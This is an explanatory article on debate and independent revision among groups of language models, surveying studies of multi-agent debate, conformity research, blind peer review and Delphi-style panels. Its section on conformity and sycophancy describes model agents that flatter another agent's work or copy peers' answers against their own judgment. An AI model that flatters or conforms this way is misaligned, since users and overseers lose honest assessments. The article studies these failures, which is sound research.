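# Debate and independent revision among groups of language models

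## Why models are put to work in groups, and what can go wrong

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a written request, called the prompt. A model run several times on the same prompt will usually produce different texts, because the software picks each next word partly at random. Multi-agent methods make use of this variation. They give the same task to several agents, which may be different models or copies of one model, and show each agent's output to the others in the hope of a better result. In a *debate*, the agents read one another's current answers or arguments and respond to them, over one or more rounds. In *independent revision*, the agents send one another feedback, and each then rewrites its own text without seeing the others' revisions.

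*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested debate on arithmetic, school mathematics, chess and factual questions, where researchers can check the answers. But people also ask language models for stories, research ideas, reviews and advice, which have no answer key.

### Three agents and a story

In *LLM Review*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had groups of models write science fiction stories of about 300 words. One prompt was for a story about a starship mechanic on a long voyage who discovers a hidden compartment, with a tone of suspicion, curiosity and some rebellious glee. Suppose three agents receive this prompt.

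An *agent* is one instance of a language model with its own prompt and its own record of what it has seen. Several agents may run on the same underlying model. They count as separate agents because one agent's record contains nothing that another has read or written, unless somebody adds it. Their prompts may differ too. For example, Li and colleagues gave each agent a lasting persona, such as a humanistic, a futuristic or an ecological writer.

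Each agent first writes a *draft* alone. Say that in A's draft the compartment hides a stowaway, that B's draft has a stowaway as well, and that C's mechanic finds trays of seedlings under a lamp. Now a *round* begins: every agent receives material from the others and produces a new version. (Usage varies. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, count the first answers as round one, so their numbers run one higher.)

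An agent's *exposure* is the part of the others' output that it gets to see, and the designs differ mostly in exposure. In a debate, C reads the current stories of A and B in every round. In an *adversarial debate*, it is also instructed to oppose or attack them. In independent revision, C reads their comments on its own draft but never their rewritten stories. Li and colleagues use a form of this that they call *blind peer review*, in which the agents critique one another's first drafts, so C does know about the stowaways. *Anonymity* is separate from exposure and means removing the labels that show who wrote what, though C may still be able to read the text. With no exposure, C just improves its own draft, which is called *self-revision*. Any group design ought to beat self-revision, since it needs only one agent.

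After the last round there are three stories, but the user wanted one. *Aggregation* turns several final versions into a single output. The agents can vote, a judge (often another language model, called an *LLM judge*) can choose, or a model can write a synthesis. These methods would also work on the three first drafts, before the agents had exchanged anything. So when a group does well, the gain may come from having three tries and a good judge, and the conversation may have added nothing.

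### Another use of the word debate

AI safety researchers also use the word "debate" for a method of oversight. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models through a game to help humans judge questions they cannot judge unaided. Two agents state answers and take turns making short statements, then a human decides who won, and one agent's win is the other's loss. They claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In their example, two agents are asked where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If Alice dropped Alaska and proposed Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was enough to beat her first answer. In the debates of Du and colleagues, however, agents are meant to drop a worse answer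 for a better one. Pulici and colleagues mark the same difference by calling their own debate "deliberative". Oversight debate has had mixed results. The literature review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) lists short debates that did not make judges more accurate, and others that did, in which the debaters had a source text that the judge could not read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses the judge's verdict as the reward in training. From here on, debate means an exchange meant to improve the output.

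### What a group might add

One reason a group may do better than a single model is that different attempts contain different errors. Du and colleagues compare using a group to solving an exam problem in two ways and looking harder when the results disagree. In one of their puzzles, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent guessed and got a total of 225 gems, while the other correctly calculated 595. After reading the second solution, the first agent corrected its number of rubies but still got the emeralds wrong, for a total of 560. It reached 595 a round later.

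How much a group can help depends on whether its members make different errors. Suppose three agents each answer yes-or-no questions and are wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong together in 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6% of cases, so a majority vote does better than any one agent. If they always fail on the same questions, the vote is also wrong 30% of the time, and the two extra agents add cost without improving accuracy. Copies of one model presumably fall somewhere in between. They share the same training, with the same gaps and habits, so it would be no surprise if two of three copies made the same mistake.

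The other reason is that a critic can catch what an author misses. C, reading A's story, may point out that the stowaway has apparently lived for months without air or food. Such feedback can lead a group to the right answer even when every agent started with a wrong one, as Du and colleagues show in some cases. A vote among the first answers could not have done this. A critic that is a copy of the author may have the same blind spot, so shared errors limit this benefit as well.

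### Conformity and sycophancy

Exchanging answers also has a drawback, because an agent may simply copy its peers. Du and colleagues described their agents as "agreeable", a word that covers two different failures, and suspected that this came from training models to follow instructions and earn human approval.

*Conformity* is adopting an answer because others hold it, rather than because of the reasons they give. C conforms when it reads the two stowaway stories and replaces the seedlings in its own story with a stowaway, although neither A nor B has argued against seedlings. If A had objected that trays of plants give the mechanic nobody to suspect, and C had changed its story for that reason, this would be persuasion, which is the purpose of the exchange.

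*Sycophancy* is agreeing with a user or another agent to please them, against the model's own judgment. For example, B shares its story with a note that it is especially proud of the ending. C would otherwise have called the ending flat, but praises it after reading the note. One author who clearly wants praise is enough to cause this, without a majority. Conformity could occur with nobody to please, from a bare count such as "two of three chose a stowaway".

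Words like "please" and "because" are shorthand here, since nobody can look up a program's motives. A researcher can instead remove one thing from the prompt, either the news that two others agree or the hint about what the author would like to hear, and run the model again to see whether the output changes. The model's "own better assessment" is then what it writes when the hint is missing. The two problems also need different remedies. Deleting B's proud note may well stop the flattery, but the model will still see the two stowaways.

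Psychologists have observed both failures in people. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, seated one male student among six to eight others and had them say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The others were working with the experimenter and gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. People who do this task without pressure err less than 1% of the time. Asch's 123 subjects went along with the wrong majority in 36.8% of their choices, though about a quarter of them never did. In interviews afterwards, some of the subjects who yielded most said they had decided "I am wrong, they are right", which is conformity in the sense above. Others gave in so as "not to spoil your results", which looks more like sycophancy toward the experimenter.

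The effect has held up in replications, perhaps at a somewhat lower level. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, cite an average error rate of 25% across 44 strict replications. In their own experiment with 210 people in Bern, the error rate was 33%, falling to 25% when they paid participants for correct answers. When the confederates took sides on political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power, 38% of answers conformed. This last result matters most for open-ended work, because political opinions, unlike line lengths, can't be checked by measurement.

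Later designs for language models can borrow mainly from Asch's variations on his experiment. A single opponent hardly moved anyone (3.6% errors). Two opponents raised the errors to 13.6% and three to 31.8%, and adding more, up to fifteen, made little further difference. One truthful partner cut the errors to a fourth. A dissenter who was even further from the truth than the majority also helped, reducing errors to 9%. The break in unanimity seems to have freed people more than support for their own view did, which gives some reason to tell one agent in a group to object. In later variants, subjects conformed less when they wrote their answers down instead of announcing them, but Franzen and Mader point to studies in which confederates who gave their judgments anonymously still swayed people. None of the percentages carry over to language models, which have no social standing to lose, and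 whether the same variations work on them needs to be tested.

### One right answer or many

In the gem puzzle, it is good if all agents end on 595. Du and colleagues wanted their agents to reach a single common answer, which is sensible where a correct answer exists, even though a group can also settle on a wrong one. The story is an *open-ended task*, one with many acceptable outputs and no answer key. If all three agents finish with a stowaway, the user gets the same idea three times and never hears of the seedlings. Li and colleagues propose a general rule that convergence benefits tasks with a checkable truth while creativity requires divergence. This rule is slightly too simple, because the seedlings may have made a dull story, in which case C was right to give them up. But on an open-ended task, nothing outside the conversation can establish whether C was right. Qian (2026), in *What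 Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, makes this point about opinion questions, where any agreement has to come from the exchange itself because there is no reference answer to converge on. Qian adds that free-form text alone does not make a task open-ended in this sense, as translation shows.

Experiments have long supported the idea that people, too, are more inventive apart, and designers of independent revision draw on this idea. They could also draw on the Delphi method of anonymous expert feedback. Osborn, who made brainstorming popular, claimed in 1957 that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Psychologists tested this by comparing real groups with *nominal groups*, which are the same number of people working alone, with their ideas pooled and duplicates removed. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) counted 22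 such experiments. The nominal groups produced more ideas in 18, and the other four, all with groups of two, showed no difference. In the first of the paper's own experiments, four people working apart produced an average of 84 different ideas when they expected to be assessed individually and 65 when they expected their work to be pooled. Groups of four that talked produced 32 and 24 under the same two conditions. The average quality of an idea was about the same, so people working apart also had more good ideas.

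Li and colleagues cite this result as a reason to let agents revise alone. It supports them less than it seems to, because Diehl and Stroebe went on to find that the loss came mainly from waiting for a turn to speak, and language models write in parallel without taking turns. In their experiment, people sat in separate rooms with signal lights and could speak only when nobody else was speaking. Output fell to 38 ideas per four people if they could hear one another and 46 if they could not. When people in these separate rooms could speak whenever they liked, it was 103. With three groups in each condition, the gap between 38 and 46 means little, but the effect of waiting for a turn is clear. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups*, a later review of three decades of this research, also gives turn-taking as the major cause. Hearing other people's ideas, which is the human counterpart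 of exposure, did little harm in this experiment.

A closer parallel is Fiore and Schooler's *Convergent or Divergent Problem Space Search* (2001), which varied the task. Asked for uses of a common object such as a newspaper, groups of three or four that talked found 3.3 on average, while nominal groups, whose members work alone and have their answers pooled, found 7.2. On anagrams, which have one solution, the talking groups were if anything slightly ahead, with 91% solved against 82%. Fiore and Schooler suspect that conversation draws everyone into the same line of search, which is also the worry about the seedlings, although having to take turns may have held the talking groups back too. In a second, smaller experiment, the groups worked on puzzles that have a single right answer but no obvious route to it, such as finding the word that links *strike*, *same* and *tennis* (it is *match*).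 Talking groups solved 43% of these and nominal groups 53%, so early agreement may hurt a group even when a task has one right answer.

The nominal group may be the most useful idea to borrow from this literature. Fiore and Schooler insist on it as a baseline because a group will nearly always outperform one individual simply by having more members. For the mechanic's story, the fair comparison is between three agents that exchange drafts or comments and three that never do, with the same judge choosing one story from each set.

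## How to run a debate, and what adversarial instructions change

Most debates among language models follow one of two patterns, both from May 2023. Either every agent reads all the other agents' answers and updates its own, or two agents take opposite sides in front of a judge.

### Answer, read, update

In the procedure of Du and colleagues, each agent first answers the question alone. The software then sends each agent the other agents' answers and asks for an updated answer. It can repeat this step for as many rounds as the user likes. No agent has a side to defend, and there is no judge.

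The wording of the prompt affects how quickly agents agree. Du and colleagues compared a prompt that asked agents to update their answers based on the other agents' opinions with one that called those opinions "additional advice". Agents given the "advice" wording took longer to agree, and their final answers were more often correct. *Free-MAD* (2025) includes this effect in a formal model of debate, in which a prompt that favours the majority speeds up agreement and even a neutral prompt moves agents somewhat toward agreement.

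The main experiments used three copies of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and two rounds of debate. On 100 arithmetic problems, debate reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for a single agent, 72.1% for self-revision, and 69.0% for a majority vote among several agents. On school mathematics, debate scored 85% and the majority vote 81%. That gap of four problems in a hundred could easily be due to chance.

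Debate also improved short biographies of computer scientists, the task in the paper closest to free writing. Their score when checked against facts from Wikipedia rose from 66.0% to 73.8%. As the debate went on, agents tended to leave out statements they disagreed on. This helps when a model invents dates, but in a story it could remove ideas that only one agent had.

### Two sides and a judge

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) found that once a model is confident of an answer, asking it to reflect produces no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. They call this problem with self-revision "degeneration of thought", and their remedy is to give the model an opponent.

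Two agents are told that they are in a debate competition and need not fully agree, since the aim is to find the correct answer. The affirmative agent gives its view. The negative agent is told that it disagrees with the affirmative side and must give its reasons and its own answer. They speak in turn, and each sees everything said so far. After each round a third agent, the judge, decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution. If it has, the debate stops. Otherwise it continues for up to three rounds, after which the judge must extract an answer from the transcript. Later users have changed parts of this setup. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a version in which the affirmative agent must restate and justify an answer from an earlier step instead of choosing its own position.

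One of the sample debates is about the average speed of Alice, who walks up a hill at 1 m/s and down again at 3 m/s. The affirmative agent averaged the two figures and answered 2 m/s. The negative agent objected that this ignores the distances, but it didn't yet have an answer. After a further exchange, the debate reached the correct solution. On a hill of length *d*, Alice covers 2*d* in a time of *d* + *d*/3, so her average speed is 1.5 m/s. The judge ruled for the negative side.

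On 200 trick questions of this kind, GPT-3.5 got 26.0% right alone, 27.5% with self-revision and 37.0% in debate. The stronger GPT-4 got 51.0% without debate. Liang and colleagues also tested translation from Chinese, where several outputs can be good. Professional translators rated the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. For sentences with an ambiguous word, the average rating was 3.14 for GPT-3.5 alone, 3.43 with self-revision and 3.78 with debate. In one case, debate replaced the literal "eat up an enemy division" with "eliminate an enemy division". Where the ambiguity depended on the rest of the sentence, debate scored only slightly higher than self-revision, at 3.67 against 3.63.

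Liang and colleagues also report greater diversity for debate, which scores 49.7 on their scale against 19.3 for self-revision. This result deserves less weight because the debate score compares the affirmative side's translation with the negative side's, and part of the difference comes from instructing the negative agent to disagree.

Both papers tested models that are now more than three years old. Their procedures are still in use, but the size of the gains they reported does not reliably predict how much debate would improve a current model.

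### Choices in setting up a debate

A user can mix parts of the two procedures and vary the number of agents. More agents bring more independent attempts, and Du and colleagues found that arithmetic accuracy kept rising as they added agents. But in the translation task of Liang and colleagues, ratings fell from 3.69 with two debaters to 3.58 with three and 3.49 with four. They attributed this to the longer transcripts, in which agents lost track of one another's views. That problem has probably shrunk as models have become better with long texts. Without a judge, three agents also have an advantage over two, because two agents that disagree cannot settle the matter by a vote. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) reports 66.6% accuracy on hard multiple-choice questions with two copies of Qwen3-32B and 72.1% with three.

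The evidence for long debates is weaker. In Du and colleagues' arithmetic task, accuracy rose up to four rounds and then levelled off. When Liang and colleagues fixed the length of every debate, translation scores were highest after one round, and letting the judge stop early did better than any fixed length. A single exchange can be enough to improve accuracy. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two different models exchanged feedback once, and their individual accuracy was higher than when they worked alone in 19 of 21 settings.

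Agents can read one another's answers in full or in summary. The full text includes the reasoning, which an agent needs to see to find a mistake in it. But full answers get long, so Du and colleagues had ChatGPT condense them when there were five or more agents, and found that this improved results. A summary loses more when the answer is a story. From "The mechanic finds seedlings," the other agents can learn C's idea but not how well C writes.

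Mixing models may help because different models should make different errors. Du and colleagues had ChatGPT and Google's Bard debate 20 mathematics problems. ChatGPT alone solved 14, Bard alone solved 11, and together they solved 17. But a weaker model can also lower a stronger one's accuracy. In Yao and colleagues' tests on commonsense questions, Qwen3-32B alone scored 85.5%, but a debate between it and Llama 3.3-70B scored 81.0%. *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) also found large differences in performance depending on which model took which role.

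The last step in a debate is to settle on a final answer. Agents can vote on the answer to a sum, but open-ended work needs a judge or a synthesis, because three stories will never match word for word. A judge helped the pairs in Yao and colleagues' experiment, raising the score of two Qwen agents on commonsense questions from 83.6% to 86.7%. But judges can be biased. Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, with the two models taking each side equally often, and it chose GPT-4's answer 256 times and GPT-3.5's 129 times. They interpreted this as bias towards the judge's own model. That may be right, but GPT-4 was also the better model, so a fair judge would also have chosen it more often. Either way, their advice to use one model for every role, or a judge that differs from all the debaters, is sensible.

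### Does an instruction to disagree improve answers?

Assigned sides and a hostile tone are easy to confuse. An agent with an assigned side must argue for it, whereas a hostile tone only makes an agent look harder for faults and leaves it free to agree if it finds none.

Liang and colleagues tested four levels of opposition, from requiring full consensus to requiring the agents to disagree on every point. Some disagreement was necessary for good translations, but total disagreement was not the best setting. They suspect that agents that are never allowed to concede begin to argue just to win.

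Assigned opposition did less well in an independent test. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, ran several kinds of debate with GPT-3.5 on seven sets of questions. In their version of Liang and colleagues' procedure, the final answer was on average less accurate than the first agent's initial answer. They attribute this to the second agent, the "devil", which has to contradict correct answers as well as wrong ones.

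They then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the agent to agree with the others a given percentage of the time. On a set of medical exam questions, adjusting this percentage improved the devil's debates by about 15%, and high agreement worked best. At 90% agreement, the procedure went from worst to best among those they tested on a larger medical set. The same setting also worked for GPT-4 but not for Mixtral 8x7B.

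On Liang and colleagues' trick arithmetic the pattern reversed, and strong disagreement helped, possibly because Smit and colleagues had turned these questions into multiple choice by listing two suggested answers. If the first agent falls for the trap, an opponent that must reject its answer has only the correct one left. An instruction to disagree would therefore help when the first answer is likely to be wrong. Trick questions are written to make that likely, unlike medical exam questions. For the mechanic's story, it is hard to say what would count as a wrong answer.

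Yao and colleagues varied tone more finely, with eight prompts ranging from "troublemaker", which reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to "peacemaker", which seeks harmony even at the expense of accuracy. Two Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on commonsense questions across all combinations, and did worst when both were peacemakers. They scored 83.6% without any such prompt, so the best combination added only 0.3 points, and a single Qwen agent did better than any pair, at 85.5%. When Qwen debated Llama, scores varied more, from 79.0% to 82.1%, and two troublemakers did best. On a harder set of questions, the best and worst combinations of those two models were 5.9 points apart. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing agreeable and disagreeable agents because mixtures often scored highest, but they picked the best of dozens of combinations after seeing the results, which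 favours lucky ones. It is safer to conclude that uniformly agreeable agents do badly.

### Do the agents reconsider?

All of these experiments count correct answers. Qian instead asked whether agents change their positions when they express disagreement, a question that also makes sense for tasks with no correct answer.

Qian had three committees of language models debate 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Each question had a fixed list of options. One committee had three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, another had three different GPT-5.6 models (Luna, Terra and Sol), and a mixed committee combined GPT-5.6 Terra with Qwen3.8-27B from Alibaba and Inkling from Thinking Machines. The members debated in pairs and in threes.

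Each member first answered alone, choosing an option and writing a paragraph of reasons. The members then took turns, with four turns per debate for pairs and five for groups of three. On each turn, one member wrote a reply to the latest message, labelled how far it agreed with that message, and gave its current choice and reasons. The other members saw only the reply.

The tone could change from turn to turn. A friendly instruction told the member to look for common ground and concede readily. A hostile one told it to stress-test every position, including its own, and to agree only if it was still convinced after trying hard to refute the other side. Neutral turns had no instruction about tone.

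Qian took five measurements, called layers: the agreement members report, the agreement their text expresses, whether their answer changes from turn to turn, how firmly they hold it, and whether their last answer differs from their first.

Reported agreement closely followed the instructions. In groups of two and three, members strongly agreed in 70.7 to 96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5 to 19.3% of hostile ones. The table gives the results for groups of two.

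| Committee (debating in pairs) | Strongly agree, friendly | Strongly agree, neutral | Strongly agree, hostile | Leaning towards disagreement, hostile | Turns on which the member switched option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% | 12.0% | 4.1% |
| Same family | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% | 23.0% | 5.2% |
| Mixed families | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% | 43.7% | 4.8% |

When the group members were copies of one model, adversarial instructions mostly turned strong agreement into agreement with reservations. Different models were more likely to disagree with each other. Strong disagreement appeared in only 9 of 7,797 replies.

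The labels were a fair description of the replies. For the second layer, an outside model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, read a sample of replies without seeing the labels or the tone instructions and gave the same rating in 81.8 to 92.2% of cases.

Members rarely changed position, as the table's last column shows. Switches were concentrated in turns where a member had faced disagreement and then reported strong agreement with the objection. In these turns, members of the two all-GPT committees always switched options and members of the mixed committee switched 55% of the time, though the sample had only 16 to 20 such turns per committee. Members that responded to disagreement by disagreeing switched at most 3.1% of the time.

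An agent might keep its option but become less sure of it, so the fourth layer measures probabilities. Qwen and Inkling are open models whose software can show how likely each possible next word is. Between one turn and the next, the probability that Qwen would name the option it already held rose from 92.1% to 95.5%, and Inkling's rose from 96.3% to 96.9%. Qian also had both models rate their agreement with their own earlier paragraph on a seven-point scale, once after the other member's argument and once after filler of similar length about a moderator noting the time. After an objection, Qwen's most likely rating dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, while Inkling's stayed at "completely agree" in 44 of 52. So objections could weaken Qwen's support for its exact reasons without changing its conclusion.

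A side result fits Liang and colleagues' original complaint. The option Qwen went on to choose had a probability of 45.9% before Qwen had given any answer and 93.0% once its answer was on record. For Inkling, the probability rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Qian sets these numbers aside because they reflect having stated an answer rather than the debate, but that effect is close to what "degeneration of thought" means. Three years later, models still tend to keep an answer once they have given it, and debating an opponent does not reliably change this.

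The fifth layer compares the start of a debate with the end. In 92.2 to 96.6% of comparisons, a member's last option was the same as its first.

These figures alone don't show that hostile debates change as few answers as friendly ones. Tone varied within each debate, and Qian sorts the changes by agreement label, not by tone. But about a third of the turns were hostile, so even if every switch had happened on a hostile turn, at most about one hostile turn in six would have changed an answer.

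In a supplementary experiment that tested opposition more directly, Qian took 300 points in the mixed pairs' debates and privately instructed one member to argue against the conclusion it had just read. Of the other member's replies, 76.0% leaned towards disagreement, compared with 25.7% when the debate ran naturally. It changed its option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4%, a difference of about four cases in 300.

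### What to make of unmoved agents

The agents may not have been stubborn, since many of them apparently had little to argue about. On the university question, Terra and Inkling both began with "completely disagree", and no debate between them should have changed that. A member instructed to oppose this view has to defend a position it doesn't hold, probably with poor arguments, and the other member may be right not to change its answer. The prompt also told members not to change their position merely because they were asked to report it. This is a reasonable precaution against random switching, since models often change an answer without hearing any argument. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o agents did so in 37% of cases without any information from peers. But the instruction may also have discouraged some genuine changes of mind.

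Counting options also misses smaller revisions. In the university debate, Terra objected to Inkling's claim that university is a fundamental right. Inkling conceded the point and rewrote its reasons but kept its option. A survey would record no change, but in a review or a piece of advice, where the user reads the reasons, this revision could be the most useful thing the debate produced. A model can also switch options without changing its view. Asked whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, Terra moved from "not a moral issue" to "morally acceptable" after Inkling pointed out how people ordinarily understand the question. Terra's view of same-sex relationships stayed the same, and only its reading of the options changed.

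Above all, Qian did not measure whether the debates improved any output. The study does show that combative language isn't evidence that a model has reconsidered its work. If A and B attack the seedlings in C's story for three rounds, a user can't infer that C has rethought the story.

Du and colleagues noticed a similar limit in their "agreeable" agents of 2023, although the results here seem to conflict with that description. Their agents gave way quickly on facts the model was unsure of, but were very hard to persuade when all copies of the model gave the same answer from the start. Survey questions on which current models already lean one way may be similar to facts the models are sure of.

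Qian suggests giving members different information, environments or tools instead of different attitudes, because agents with the same prompt and knowledge have little new information to exchange. This is plausible, since the argument that changed Terra's position included a consideration missing from Terra's own reasoning, but Qian leaves testing it to future work.

Another approach changes what agents must respond to. Bao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Sharing*, point out that in an ordinary debate every agent sees all the answers but none is assigned to examine a particular one. They added a step before each revision in which every agent writes advice to every other agent about that agent's answer. The advice may support, rebut, refine or ask a question, and the recipient may ignore it. They reject fixed adversarial roles because an agent in such a role attacks sound reasoning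 as well as unsound reasoning.

With four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the extra advice step raised the average accuracy of individual agents by 3.6 points over ordinary debate on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and questions that invite common misconceptions. The gain was largest in mathematics, where accuracy rose from 29.8% to 35.4%. The step requires more computation because four agents write twelve pieces of advice in every round. Adding only the new method's general debate instructions, without the advice, improved accuracy by less than one point on average, so most of the benefit apparently came from requiring agents to comment on a particular answer.

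## How to run independent revision with exchanged feedback

Independent revision keeps the kind of advice that Bao and colleagues added to debate, but models don't see, at a minimum, each other's revised answers. Its main human forerunner is the Delphi method, which the American research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s for questions that experts can judge but whose answers nobody can look up.

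### The Delphi method

Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, wanted the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. They asked seven people how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The panel had four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*.

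In a Delphi study, experts exchange views through a moderator rather than face to face. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone, giving an estimate and the reasons for it. The moderator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments. Each expert revises alone, and the moderator repeats the cycle, often until the estimates settle. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires. The moderator invites experts whose answers lie outside the middle half of the group's answers to defend or reconsider them, and so asks for more justification from them than from the rest.

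*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that estimates usually move closer together from round to round. A method for reaching consensus should produce this convergence, but it isn't evidence of accuracy, because experts who drift towards the average also converge. Anonymity spares experts from contradicting a colleague in person, but they still learn what most of the group thinks. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a critique published by RAND itself, called the conventional Delphi method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and called for more rigorous questionnaires instead.

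### Blind peer review

Li and colleagues replace the moderator's summary with critiques. In the first phase, *compose*, each agent writes a draft from the prompt and its own persona. In the *review* phase, each agent reads the others' drafts and comments on specific matters such as originality, imagery, depth of character and the consistency of the invented science. In the *private revision* phase, each agent uses the feedback it received to rewrite its own draft, without seeing the others' revisions.

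Here is how one round might go for the story about the starship mechanic. A and B have hidden a stowaway in the compartment, and C has hidden trays of seedlings. The agents write six reviews:

- A tells B that the ending comes too suddenly, and tells C that plants give the mechanic nobody to suspect.
- B tells A that readers will expect a stowaway, and tells C that the lamp would show up in the ship's power records.
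- C tells A that the stowaway has lived for months without food, and tells B that the mechanic sounds frightened where the prompt asked for glee.

C now keeps the seedlings and uses both objections. In its revision, the mechanic checks the power records, finds that somebody altered them, and begins to suspect the captain. A gives the stowaway a hoard of stolen rations, and B rewrites the mechanic's voice. In a debate, C would next read two improved stowaway stories and might become less likely to keep the seedlings. In independent revision, C isn't shown whether A and B kept their stowaways.

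Private revision also has the drawback that agents can't coordinate their changes. Suppose C had told both A and B that their stories shared an idea. Each might have dropped the stowaway, possibly for the same replacement, because neither could see that the other had already dropped it. Agents that read one another's revisions could at least avoid this.

This procedure reduces agents' exposure to each other's drafts but doesn't eliminate it. A has to read C's draft to review it, and can then borrow the seedlings. It is unclear how much of this reading carries over into the revision, because Li and colleagues first write that an agent revises from its own draft and the feedback, and then that it sees the initial drafts and the feedback. A user who wants less exposure can write the revision prompt from scratch and include only the agent's own draft and the critiques of it. The agent would then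 see its peers' ideas only if a critic mentioned them.

The word "blind" is a little misleading. Li and colleagues took it from double-blind academic reviewing, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities, but they use it for the hidden revisions. They don't say whether their software removes the agents' names from drafts and reviews. Removing the names might make little difference in their setup, because each agent keeps one persona throughout, and it isn't hard to guess that the seedlings came from the ecological writer.

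A bigger gap is that Li and colleagues ran three rounds but don't specify which drafts the agents review in the second and third. If agents review the latest versions, they see how their peers revised, which the method is supposed to prevent. If they review the first drafts again, they comment on passages that the writers may already have changed. One solution is to separate reviewing from writing, so that agents see their peers' latest drafts only when reviewing. This needs no extra calls to the model. The software only has to start each review with an empty conversation history and exclude peers' drafts from the writer's prompts.

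### Counting the calls

With three agents, one round takes 3 drafts, 6 reviews and 3 revisions, for a total of 12 model calls. If each agent reviews both peers in a single call, the reviews take 3 calls and the total falls to 9. For *n* agents, the totals are *n*² + *n* with separate reviews and 3*n* with combined ones, so separate reviews require many more calls in a larger group. Combined reviews also let the critic compare drafts, since C can point out that A and B had the same idea only if it is given both stories.

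Li and colleagues estimate that their method uses about nine times as much compute as a single agent writing once. This matches one round with combined reviews, but not three full rounds, which would take 21 calls with combined reviews and 30 with separate ones because each further round adds new reviews and revisions. The figure may cover only one round, or it may come from multiplying three agents by three rounds. The number of calls is only a rough measure of compute, because a review may be much shorter than a story but have a longer prompt.

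The choice of three agents and three rounds comes from trials by Li and colleagues with Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, and with GPT-4o as the judge. Scores fell on every criterion with four or more agents, and most peaked at three rounds. Li and colleagues suspect that too many reviews dilute the feedback. A stronger model may handle five reviews of one story better, so these numbers are only a starting point.

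The source of the feedback may also matter. Li and colleagues used a design in which one "teacher" agent advised all the writers. They suspected that advice from a single source steers the writers towards similar revisions, even though the writers don't critique one another. The same concern applies to a Delphi panel, where everyone receives the same summary.

### A panel with a mediator

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, use language models for both the experts and the moderator, whom they call the mediator. Their panels usually have five agents that run on one model and differ in persona. For questions about cybersecurity, one agent is a specialist in taking malware apart, for example, and another is a former intelligence analyst. In round *r*, agent *j* gives the estimate

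q̂ⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ = M(Q, E, πⱼ, F⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾)

where M is the language model, Q the quantity in question, E the evidence, πⱼ the agent's persona and F⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾ the mediator's feedback on the previous round. F⁽⁰⁾ is empty, so the first estimates are independent. No peer's text appears in the formula, which means that everything an agent learns about the others has to pass through F.

The mediator reports statistics such as the mean, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and where the panel agrees or disagrees. It does not name any agent and must not recommend a value. Each agent then revises or confirms its estimate and gives a short justification. After the last round, the software usually takes the mean of the estimates, or the median if a few very large values would distort the mean.

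Five estimates, one summary and five revisions make 11 calls per quantity. In one of Lorenz and Fritz's experiments, GPT-5.1 estimated five quantities in 55 calls, which took five minutes and cost $1.69. They say a three-round study with human experts usually takes three to four months.

### What the estimation results test

The study's most impressive results come from a test in which the panelists exchanged no feedback. Lorenz and Fritz gave a panel the scores of various AI systems on a cybersecurity benchmark, held one score back, and asked for an estimate of it. On three benchmarks, the average estimates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 panels correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. These estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 points for the plain average of the remaining scores.

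The models were apparently not repeating scores from their training data, since they missed by 18.9 and 13.4 points when asked to recall the scores on one benchmark without any other information. But they did rely on being told which systems they were judging. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names and descriptions of both the systems and the benchmarks, the correlation turned negative on two of the three benchmarks.

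In all of these tests, each agent answered only once and received no feedback. The results are good evidence for averaging five separate estimates, but they don't show whether a mediator improves those estimates.

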